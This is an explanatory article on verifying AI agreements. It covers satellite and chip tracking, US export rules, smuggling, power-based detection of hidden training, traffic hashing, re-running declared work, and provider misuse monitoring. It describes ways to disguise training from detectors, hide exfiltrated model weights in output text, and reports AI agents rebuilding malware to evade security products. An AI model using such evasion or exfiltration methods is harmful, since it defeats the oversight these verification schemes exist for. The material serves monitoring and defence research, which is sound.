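Public information about where AI chips are and who owns them has large gaps. Epoch AI, whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It had identified the buildings that house only 15% of them, about 3 million, although it had looked only for large sites. It could name the companies that owned 15.7 million. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million belonging to small firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

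Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in *H100-equivalents*, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which stand out beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

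Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, but an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 MW.

The 10 MW limit is uncertain because it comes from one classifier of satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. A classifier that detected 53% of small sites would still miss four in a row about 5% of the time, so the standard the previous section applied to failed hacking attempts rules out only higher detection rates. Intelligence agencies may also do better than researchers with public images. But nobody was trying to hide the data centres in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents,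 though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide.

### How large a training run could stay hidden

An H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, roughly 40% of its theoretical peak. A site with 5,000 of them performs 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 58 days and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about 580 days. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a site would draw about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes but too little for satellites to detect it reliably.

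| H100s at the site | Approximate power | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 5,000 | 6 MW | 6 days | 58 days | 580 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

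Four of the eight proposals are complete agreements, and they would ban training above very different limits: 10²⁴ FLOP in a 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁵ in another, and 10²⁷ in the other two. A site with 1,000 chips could break the 10²⁴ limit in a month and would look like a supermarket from above. The draft treaty deals with this by monitoring any group of more than 16 H100s. No satellite could find a group that small, so the treaty relies on tracking chips.

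Training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP at a single site would take about 100,000 chips and 100 MW for most of a year, which would be hard to hide. A government willing to take 19 months could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run at one site using less than 10 MW. Satellite search therefore becomes unreliable for finding single-site training somewhere between 10²⁷ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

Splitting a training run across sites weakens even the higher limit. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites of 5,000, and think a state would accept a cost penalty of, for example, 30%. If that penalty were extra training time, the run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over a year, with each site drawing only 6 MW. The cheating state would still have to obtain 100,000 chips unnoticed, about a tenth of the roughly one million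 that Koopmanschap and Barten think are unaccounted for worldwide. If chips can be split up like this, controlling their acquisition protects a threshold better than satellite monitoring does.

### The US rules in force

No international agreement of this kind exists. The most important controls in force are American export rules, which are meant to deny chips to rivals rather than to verify a mutual promise. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 but has since relaxed some limits. On 15 January 2026 it began reviewing sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The text of the rule, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment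 and the applicant to list remote users in China and seven other places.

Until November, a Chinese company could often get around the export controls by renting chips in another country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is intended to stop this. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

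"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with, added up over all the chips. One H100 has a total of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed above, these would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. A limit this low is practical because the operator already knows that the data centre exists and can find out who rents it, so nobody has to search for it by satellite.

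The rule also counts "linked" data centres together if their networks let them share work as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting a job. A customer might still do so by renting from several unconnected providers, especially if a front company signed the contracts. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

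The same rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the government had never enforced.

### Chip-location bills in Congress

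The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to verify whether someone has diverted them. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists options including pings, inspections of the buyer's site and statements by companies. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical talks, "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account fits with *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), which notes that engineers have already demonstrated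 delay-based checks on H100s.

The bill is close to becoming law. Negotiators added it and two other bills on chip exports, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, to the annual defence bill, whose text appeared on 8 December 2026. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was expected to pass the controls within days. As of 9 December, neither chamber had held its final vote.

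The effect of the Chip Security Act would depend heavily on which option the Commerce Department chose. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, rightly points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An operator might therefore have time to fill the gaps. That version also gives the department up to a year to impose the first requirements.

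### Smuggling and sovereignty

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI compute and would fill more than 130 sites of 5,000 chips. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000, and many of those are still unproven in court. The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of it, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

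In one of the larger cases, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown in court where the other 50,000 went. A registry that compared imports with inspected stock would have flagged the gap automatically, so inspectors could have asked about it much sooner.

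A system for tracking AI chips has to check the owners behind each buyer as well as the serial numbers, because watching factories doesn't reveal who is really buying. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, including through universities and shipments via Southeast Asia.

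Other countries may accept American chips but not American control over them. Nvidia has campaigned against the Chip Security Act with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids such mechanisms, but the passage it quotes is weaker than a ban. It says only that nobody may read the bill as *requiring* a kill switch or similar device. Still, a ping reveals only a chip's rough location, not the data on it, so the objection applies much more strongly to remote shutdown than to location checks.

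Ansari considers the power to disable chips remotely a political problem more than a technical one, since many states would refuse to give one government so much leverage over them. Researchers have suggested requiring approval from several governments, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. For location checks, CSET wants an independent company certified by BIS to run the servers. That might satisfy American allies but probably not China. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse these political and legal barriers or how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement.

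### Falling compute needs and limits on research

Compute thresholds also become less effective over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in roughly two years, and the hidden site with 5,000 H100s could train it in 58 days instead of 580. Chips' computing power per watt also grows about 1.6 times each year, so after two years a 6 MW site could hold about two and a half times as much computing power.

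One response is to keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction makes hidden sites harder to find. Another is to slow the improvement by restricting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to support such restrictions and check compliance, but does not specify which research to ban.

Small experiments would be very hard to detect. Scher cites a study which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took less than roughly 10²¹ FLOP of total computation, which eight H100s could do in under four days. Eight chips fit in one server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such servers.

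Verifiers would therefore have to rely much more on people. Scher thinks informants and traditional intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects, and suggests paying whistleblowers. The US financial regulator gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Probably thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier, few enough for governments to know who most of them are. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

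Known AI companies would face closer checks. Automated tools could review their code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would need to confirm that the tools had checked all the code. Inspectors could also examine any large training run on monitored chips for undeclared methods. This could expose hidden research, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and a secret team would eventually want a big cluster to test them. A team with its own hidden cluster could avoid this inspection.

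The approach would be much weaker if AI systems did most of the research. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model but hardly any human experts, so there would be fewer people to interview or to inform on it. Scher names secret data centres as the hardest problem for research limits, so these limits, which are meant to protect compute thresholds, also depend on finding hidden chips.

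Enforcement could do serious harm too. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, sting operations and review of papers before publication. The paper warns that governments could misuse some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. Partly to prevent abuse by foreign authorities, it proposes international search warrants that would need approval from a judge appointed with the host country's consent. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though no country has ever done so.

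## Checking what a data centre is computing

Inspectors who have found every chip in a data centre still don't know what the chips are doing. The chips might be used to answer customers' questions, as the owner declared, or to train a model that an agreement forbids. As in a secure model test, the inspectors have to find out without seeing the owner's parameters, data or code.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into four tasks. For declared work, the verifier has to check that the operator described it truthfully and that the models meet the rules. For undeclared work, it has to account for all the computing at known sites and rule out hidden sites. Apart from testing models and searching for hidden sites, the verifier has to establish whether the declared work ran and whether anything else ran beside it. Most methods can establish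 only one of these, so serious proposals combine several methods.

### Six layers and a neutral data centre

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance with a whole agreement by itself. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use separate devices, with one tapping the cables that carry data between chips and the other measuring physical quantities such as power. The last three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

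The layers that rely on people could start soonest, because interviewing engineers takes no new technology. How well these layers work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but many have yet to be built or stress-tested.

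Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic about timing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report, they conclude that countries could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology. They think rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after a few years of serious effort. They expect detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons to remain very hard to verify, for political as well as technical reasons. They also find that research and policy work done now would make later agreements cheaper and less risky.

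They reached these conclusions under four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- A treaty might have to cover even that secret work in detail.

A scheme that works under all four should also work in easier conditions. But the forecast assumes political will, and the report came out in July 2025, so the few years of serious effort have barely begun.

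In the Oxford design, the operator's chips or network equipment first compute a hash of the code, data and parameters in use. The operator keeps the originals and gives the verifier only the hashes. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the operator sends the matching originals, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Computers there check that the originals match the hashes, run the verifier's tests and release only the results.

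Several methods could supply the evidence for such a scheme or add to it.

| Method | Record | Comparison | What the verifier learns | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power or current meter | Electricity drawn by a chip or a building | Known patterns of training, or of the declared work | The kind of work and very roughly how much | Tests on single chips; simulations of whole sites |
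| Chip telemetry | The chip's own readings of power, temperature and memory use | Known patterns of training | The kind of work | Tests on up to eight chips; no tamper-proof readings yet |
| Network taps | Hashes of data entering and leaving | Originals that the operator produces on request | Hashes, then test results | Detailed design, no device |
| Re-running a sample | Hashes of saved stages of the work | A fresh run of the same stage | Whether the two match | Demonstrations with cooperative operators |
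| Cryptographic proofs | A mathematical proof made during the work | A public hash of the model | Whether the declared computation was correct | Too slow for large models; lighter versions prove less |
| Mechanisms built into chips | A signed log of the chip's work | The operator's declaration | Potentially the most detail of any method | Parts exist, but a state could probably break them |

### Recognising training from the outside

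A chip's power draw can reveal training because it drops noticeably at the end of each training step, when the model's parameters are updated. Inference doesn't need this update. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces. The chip ran 17 open-weight language models, each in inference and in three kinds of training, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier first separated AI work from other work, then training from inference. It was 97% accurate across the three categories, including for models it had not seen before.

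They then recorded another 680 traces in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. For each disguise, they tested a detector trained on examples of the other three. The detectors caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. They caught the fourth 48–88% of the time, and adding a special rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

Nvidia chips already report their own power draw, temperature, memory use and several other readings, so a verifier may not need a probe. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine such readings every second from nine chip models, over 1,404 runs. In five rounds, one side devised ways to disguise training and the other retrained the detector. Detection was lowest when the side hiding the training had studied the detector's inner workings. Most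 of the disguises worked poorly, and the detector caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips. But the operator controls the software that reads these values and could report false ones. A treaty could rely on this method only if someone built a tamper-resistant way to read and sign the data.

A meter on a building's power supply is easier to install and protect than a probe on every chip. When a large cluster trains a model, its chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, so the power rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this signal and wrote a program that detects training by following the rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The researchers tested eight ways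 to hide training, and only one seriously weakened detection. In a small experiment, the most effective form of that method needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model.

In November, Kimpson (2026) tried a different comparison in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. His detector learned only the operator's permitted work (here, generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle) rather than what training looks like, and flagged anything else. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU, with short episodes of training hidden among the permitted work. The detector found all 188 episodes that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds.

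| Study | Measurement | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one H200 | 97% accuracy in sorting three kinds of work | 48–88% caught; at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% caught |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole data centre | At least 96% caught within five minutes | 27% caught within five minutes; 87% within a day |
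| Kimpson | Current into one H200, compared with declared work | 100% caught | At least 99.9% caught |

Kimpson's detector faced easier tests than the others, although its results, in the last row, look best. His disguises did not adapt to the detector, and he left out the one that Gargiulo and Kulp had found hardest to detect. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, when it was generating text. The detector raised no alarms in that half hour, which is too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour.

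His approach also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves something out, the detector may sound almost continuously whenever that work runs, and the verifier will notice. But someone who tampers with the recording could make the detector miss hidden training. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recording and later run known training to check that the detector still flags it. They also need to record on several days, because a detector that had learned from a few minutes on one day wrongly flagged 29% of honest text generation on the other days.

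### How much computation a power meter can miss

Recognising training is different from measuring how much of it took place, which matters if an agreement sets a compute threshold. The total energy a site uses is a poor measure, because the energy cost of an operation varies with the data and the kind of arithmetic. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden work this uncertainty allows:

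hidden operations ≤ [(*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) × declared operations + Δ*E*] / *r*<sub>hidden</sub>

Here *r*<sub>high</sub> and *r*<sub>low</sub> are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly take, and *r*<sub>hidden</sub> is the least that a hidden one could take. Δ*E* is the uncertainty about fans, idle chips and other overheads. Suppose an operator declares 100 operations that could each take 0.8 to 1.2 units of energy, ignoring overheads. The declared work alone could use up to 120 units, so the verifier can't object to any total up to that. If the declared work really took 80 units, the other 40 could have powered 50 hidden operations at 0.8 units each. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

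On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case for hidden computation was 1.16 times the machine's whole declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because some kinds of operation run faster than the declared kind. This bound combines the worst value of every uncertain quantity, which a real operator might not achieve together, but a practical schedule still hid at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. A power meter by itself is therefore almost useless for enforcing a compute threshold.

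The limit is much lower if the verifier can re-run the declared work under known conditions and measure the resources it uses. With the tightest restrictions, it falls to 0.059. Even that fraction is a lot of computing at a very large site. For 100,000 H100s, 5.9% of theoretical peak is roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the hidden share could in the worst case perform 10²⁵ operations in about three weeks.

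### Hashing the traffic

The output of a hidden job has to leave the data centre before anyone can use it elsewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The device hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the traffic itself and must produce any part that the verifier later selects.

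The operator worries that the device will leak secrets to the verifier, so an optical splitter gives the operator an exact copy of everything the verifier receives. The verifier worries that the operator will smuggle data out in details such as the timing of messages, so the device releases messages on a fixed schedule and overwrites details the operator could exploit. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs. Neither has to trust a processor made by the other, which would help greatly if the two sides were the United States and China.

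The verifier can check a small random sample of the records. If 0.1% of them were false, checking 3,200 would give a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody has built one yet, and it would still leave two gaps. Taps at the edge of the site monitor what leaves, not the computation inside, so the operator could still run a forbidden model and use it on site. An AI model's answers can also carry hidden data, because their wording is partly random.

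Re-running the model to check its answers limits this second problem. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) had a trusted computer repeat a model's work with the same random numbers and check whether the model would plausibly have chosen each word. On a model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the data that could leave unnoticed to under 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. They estimated that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. Cankaya and colleagues used the same result to calculate that a model of that size could still be stolen from a cluster of 200,000 chips in under three days, because so many chips produce far more text. The check may therefore be adequate for a modest service but not for the largest sites.

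### Re-running a sample of the declared work

Verifiers can check training in a similar way without repeating all of it. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a method in which the operator saves the model's parameters at regular intervals and publishes hashes of these checkpoints. The verifier then picks random segments of the training between checkpoints, reruns each one from its starting checkpoint and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Because the verifier picks the segments only after the hashes are published, the operator can't do just those segments properly. *OVIG* (2026) uses the same order for the same reason.

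The arithmetic is the same as for chips missing from a registry, so repeating 300 random segments would probably expose an operator that had falsified 1% of all segments. For a 10²⁶ FLOP run divided into 100,000 segments, the verifier would repeat 0.3% of the work, which would take 1,000 H100s about nine days. That is affordable, but the neutral data centre would have to be large. If the operator had falsified only one segment, for instance to add a small amount of forbidden data, the verifier would have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

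Re-running a computation often gives a slightly different answer, even when the operator is honest. Computers round off after each addition, so the order in which many chips add up their results changes the total a little. The verifier must allow some difference, and a dishonest operator might exploit the allowance. *OPEN-1B* (2026), from the AI computing company Gensyn, removes this difficulty for one training run. Gensyn fixed the order of every operation, so anyone with ordinary hardware can replay a single step and get exactly the same bits. Replaying the entire run on one machine isn't feasible, so many auditors have to share the steps. Gensyn wanted people to audit its model, but a treaty would need companies running much larger jobs to fix the order of their operations too, and the auditors would have to work without seeing the data.

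Sampling also works for finished models. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives the example of a provider that cheats on one request in ten and a check that detects only 1% of the cheating. About 3,000 random checks would still expose the provider with 95% probability, as long as the check never flags an honest provider.

Re-running declared work proves that it took place but does not detect other work on the same chips. Baker and colleagues therefore pair re-running with power sensors, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing.

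### Cryptographic proofs and trusted chips

To re-run a computation, someone must have the model. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this by showing mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. Rinberg and colleagues report that generating such proofs for models the size of Llama 2 takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. At 100 seconds per token, a thousand-token answer would take more than a day. Proving that training was done correctly is harder, because training runs for a long time and each step depends on the last. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the work on training proofs as early prototypes.

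Lighter methods are faster but give less certainty. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to the intermediate results inside a model and then proves selected ones on request. On Llama 2, this added only 0.97% to the provider's time, and the verifier needed just 0.12% of the inference time. However, the verifier checks only some of the model's layers, so a wrong result in another layer can go undetected. The method also needs a trusted party to set it up, and two rival states would have to agree on who that was.

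The chips doing the computing would provide the most direct evidence. *Secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could keep a signed log of the code, data and model behind each result. The enclaves used in secure evaluation could check the log without exposing it. Baker and colleagues think this could be the most precise method, since the other technical layers rely on inferring the chip's activity from outside.

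Like Scher and Thiergart, however, they doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's relevant security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers often can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, so a serious one could require replacing millions of expensive chips. Harack and colleagues value existing enclaves but doubt that new on-chip mechanisms will arrive soon. Such mechanisms would take years to design and come into wide use, and nobody can check the complete structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues estimate that devices outside the chip might take only months, because these can be simple enough for both sides to inspect. Separate devices look like the better option for an agreement in the next few years.

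### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose it catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 3% of innocent cases, close to the 98.9% and 3.06% that Rahman and Tajdari found. If one check in 1,000 involves a violation, 100,000 checks include 100 violations and 99,900 innocent cases. The detector catches 99 of the violations but also flags 2,997 innocent cases, so only about 3% of its alarms are real.

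Running a second check with the same error rates on only the flagged cases helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's.

| Checks that must all raise an alarm | Violations caught, out of 100 | Innocent cases flagged, out of 99,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 99 | 2,997 | 3% |
| Two independent checks | 98 | 90 | 52% |
| Two checks, where a tenth of the first one's false alarms always fool the second | 98 | 381 | 20% |
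| Three independent checks | 97 | 3 | 97% |

It is difficult to find two checks that fail independently. A power meter and the chip's own readings both respond to the same electricity, so harmless work with a power pattern like that of training could easily set off false alarms in both. Re-running a sample of the declared work would be a much better second check alongside a power meter, because it fails for different reasons. Requiring two alarms also means missing more violations. If a disguise halves the detection rate of each check independently, the pair will catch only about a quarter as many violations.

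Frequent checks produce more false alarms. A verifier that examined each of 5,000 chips every 30 seconds would make 14.4 million checks a day and, at a 3.06% error rate, would get about 440,000 false alarms, more than any inspectorate could investigate. The practical answer is to accumulate evidence before raising an alarm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated whole data centres and combined the five-minute readings from each full day. Their method raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without hidden training.

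Even a correct alarm may not mean a violation. Kimpson's detector reacts to any undeclared work, including harmless work that somebody forgot to declare. He compares its alarms to "anomalies" in nuclear inspections, which oblige inspectors to investigate but don't establish guilt. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. After that, the verifier could demand more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties. This gradual approach seems right because a first alarm would usually be wrong.

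### From one chip to a data centre

The experiments with real current measurements each used a single H200 chip, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands of chips. When Kimpson ran the published, hardened version of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector on his own data from the same chip model, it classified every recording of prompt reading as training. Reading prompts is a normal part of answering them, so the detector would constantly have reported training at a company that was only running a chatbot.

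Rahman and Tajdari's results give some reason for optimism, because their detector worked well on chip models left out of its training data and on groups of up to eight chips, though a data centre has far more. The whole-site results come from a simulation, partly because companies keep measurements of their facilities secret. The simulation used the researchers' own model of inference power, which had not been checked against real traces. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on several chips with an external meter. Until someone does this at a large site, with an opponent trying to avoid detection, the detection rates justify funding the technology but not accusing a country.

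These tools would do little about crime even if they worked perfectly. A model that writes a fraudulent message or searches a hospital's network for weaknesses is running inference, and its power use looks much like that of a model helping with homework. Re-running the work would confirm that the declared model produced the message, but not whether the message was part of a fraud. To find that out, someone has to look at what the customer is asking for. These methods are designed to hide that from the verifier, but the company running the model can often see it.

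## Customer checks, misuse monitoring and open-weight models

A company that runs an AI model can usually read what its customers ask, so its checks are among the few that can reach criminals. But these checks cover only the company's own service, and a criminal can switch to a stolen account, another provider or a downloaded model.

### One account at a model provider

A fraudster who wants a chatbot to write love letters to strangers opens an account with an email address, often a phone number, and a payment card if he wants more than free use. Banks call this a *know-your-customer* check, although they would also ask for an identity document. AI providers seldom ask ordinary users for one, but since 2025 OpenAI has asked some developers for government ID before giving them access to its most advanced models.

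The provider also limits what the account can do by training the model to refuse plainly criminal requests and capping how much each customer can use. Separate programs called *classifiers* check requests and answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic explained in 2025 that classifiers can check an answer before or after the customer receives it, and that other tools summarise large numbers of conversations to reveal patterns.

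Those patterns matter because each message in a fraud can look harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that used its Claude model to run more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, about 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments.

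If an alarm looks serious, an investigator reads the flagged conversations and looks for linked accounts, such as those that share a payment card or network address. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a further step, in which staff try to identify who is behind the activity where the evidence allows. The company then bans the accounts, improves its classifiers and may tell other companies or the police.

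A ban achieves much more if it comes quickly. In one of Anthropic's cases, thieves used a stolen access key for about three weeks. In another, a banned operator returned within days. An offender who keeps each account for 21 days and needs 3 days to replace it has access 88% of the time (21/24). Banning each account after one day would cut that to 25% (1/4), even if replacing it still took 3 days.

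### One customer renting chips

The fraudster could also rent chips from a cloud company and run a model himself. The company takes his name and card details and checks the name against sanctions lists. It will probably give a new customer a low quota of AI chips and make him apply for more.

After that, the cloud company usually knows much less than a model provider. It can see the bill, how heavily the chips are used and how much data goes in and out, but it doesn't normally look at what the customer is computing. Many warnings come from outsiders who complain that a rented machine is attacking them. Staff review the complaint, ask the customer to explain, suspend the machines if necessary and keep records in case the police ask for them.

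Anthropic's report describes a case that a cloud company could miss. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used ten rented Amazon servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys left in the code. Downloading public apps looks innocent, so Amazon would have had little reason to investigate. Anthropic could see much more because the suspect also used Claude.

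### Which steps the law requires

In the United States and Europe, companies do most customer checks and misuse monitoring voluntarily. China's rules go furthest, requiring real-name registration for generative AI services and obliging providers to act against users who break the law.

| Step | Model provider | Cloud company | Main legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Email, phone, payment card | Name, payment card, sanctions lists | US sanctions law forbids dealing with listed people; China requires real names |
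| Limits on use | Refusals and usage caps | Quotas on chips | EU law makes providers of the most powerful models reduce serious risks, but leaves the method to them |
| Automated monitoring | Classifiers, summaries of conversations | Alerts about payments and traffic | China requires providers to deal with illegal content; the US has no general duty |
| Human review | Investigators read flagged conversations | Staff examine complaints | Rarely specified |
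| Ban | Closing linked accounts | Suspending machines | China requires providers to restrict or suspend users who act illegally |
| Report to authorities | Mostly the company's choice | Mostly the company's choice | US providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material they learn of; EU hosting services must report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety; China requires reports of illegal use |

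In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025. The November 2026 rule on remote access requires operators to find out who is behind some very large rentals, but a criminal needs far fewer chips than those rentals involve.

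### What the 2026 misuse reports caught

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp pointed to a network, very probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams and to impersonate police. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed technical clues to other companies and the authorities. Some conversations mentioned debts, detention and escape attempts, so some of the people typing the messages may have been trafficking victims. Banning accounts doesn't help those victims, so reporting such cases to the authorities is especially important.

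Anthropic's report covers seven kinds of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. In the most serious espionage case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer detected.

The main criminal case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) involved criminals who planned a mass attack using a *zero-day*, a software flaw unknown to the program's maker. Their code got around two-factor login on a popular administration tool. Investigators were highly confident that the criminals had used AI, partly because the code contained tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score. They did not believe the model was Google's Gemini, and if they were right, monitoring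 Gemini accounts could not have revealed the plan. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack.

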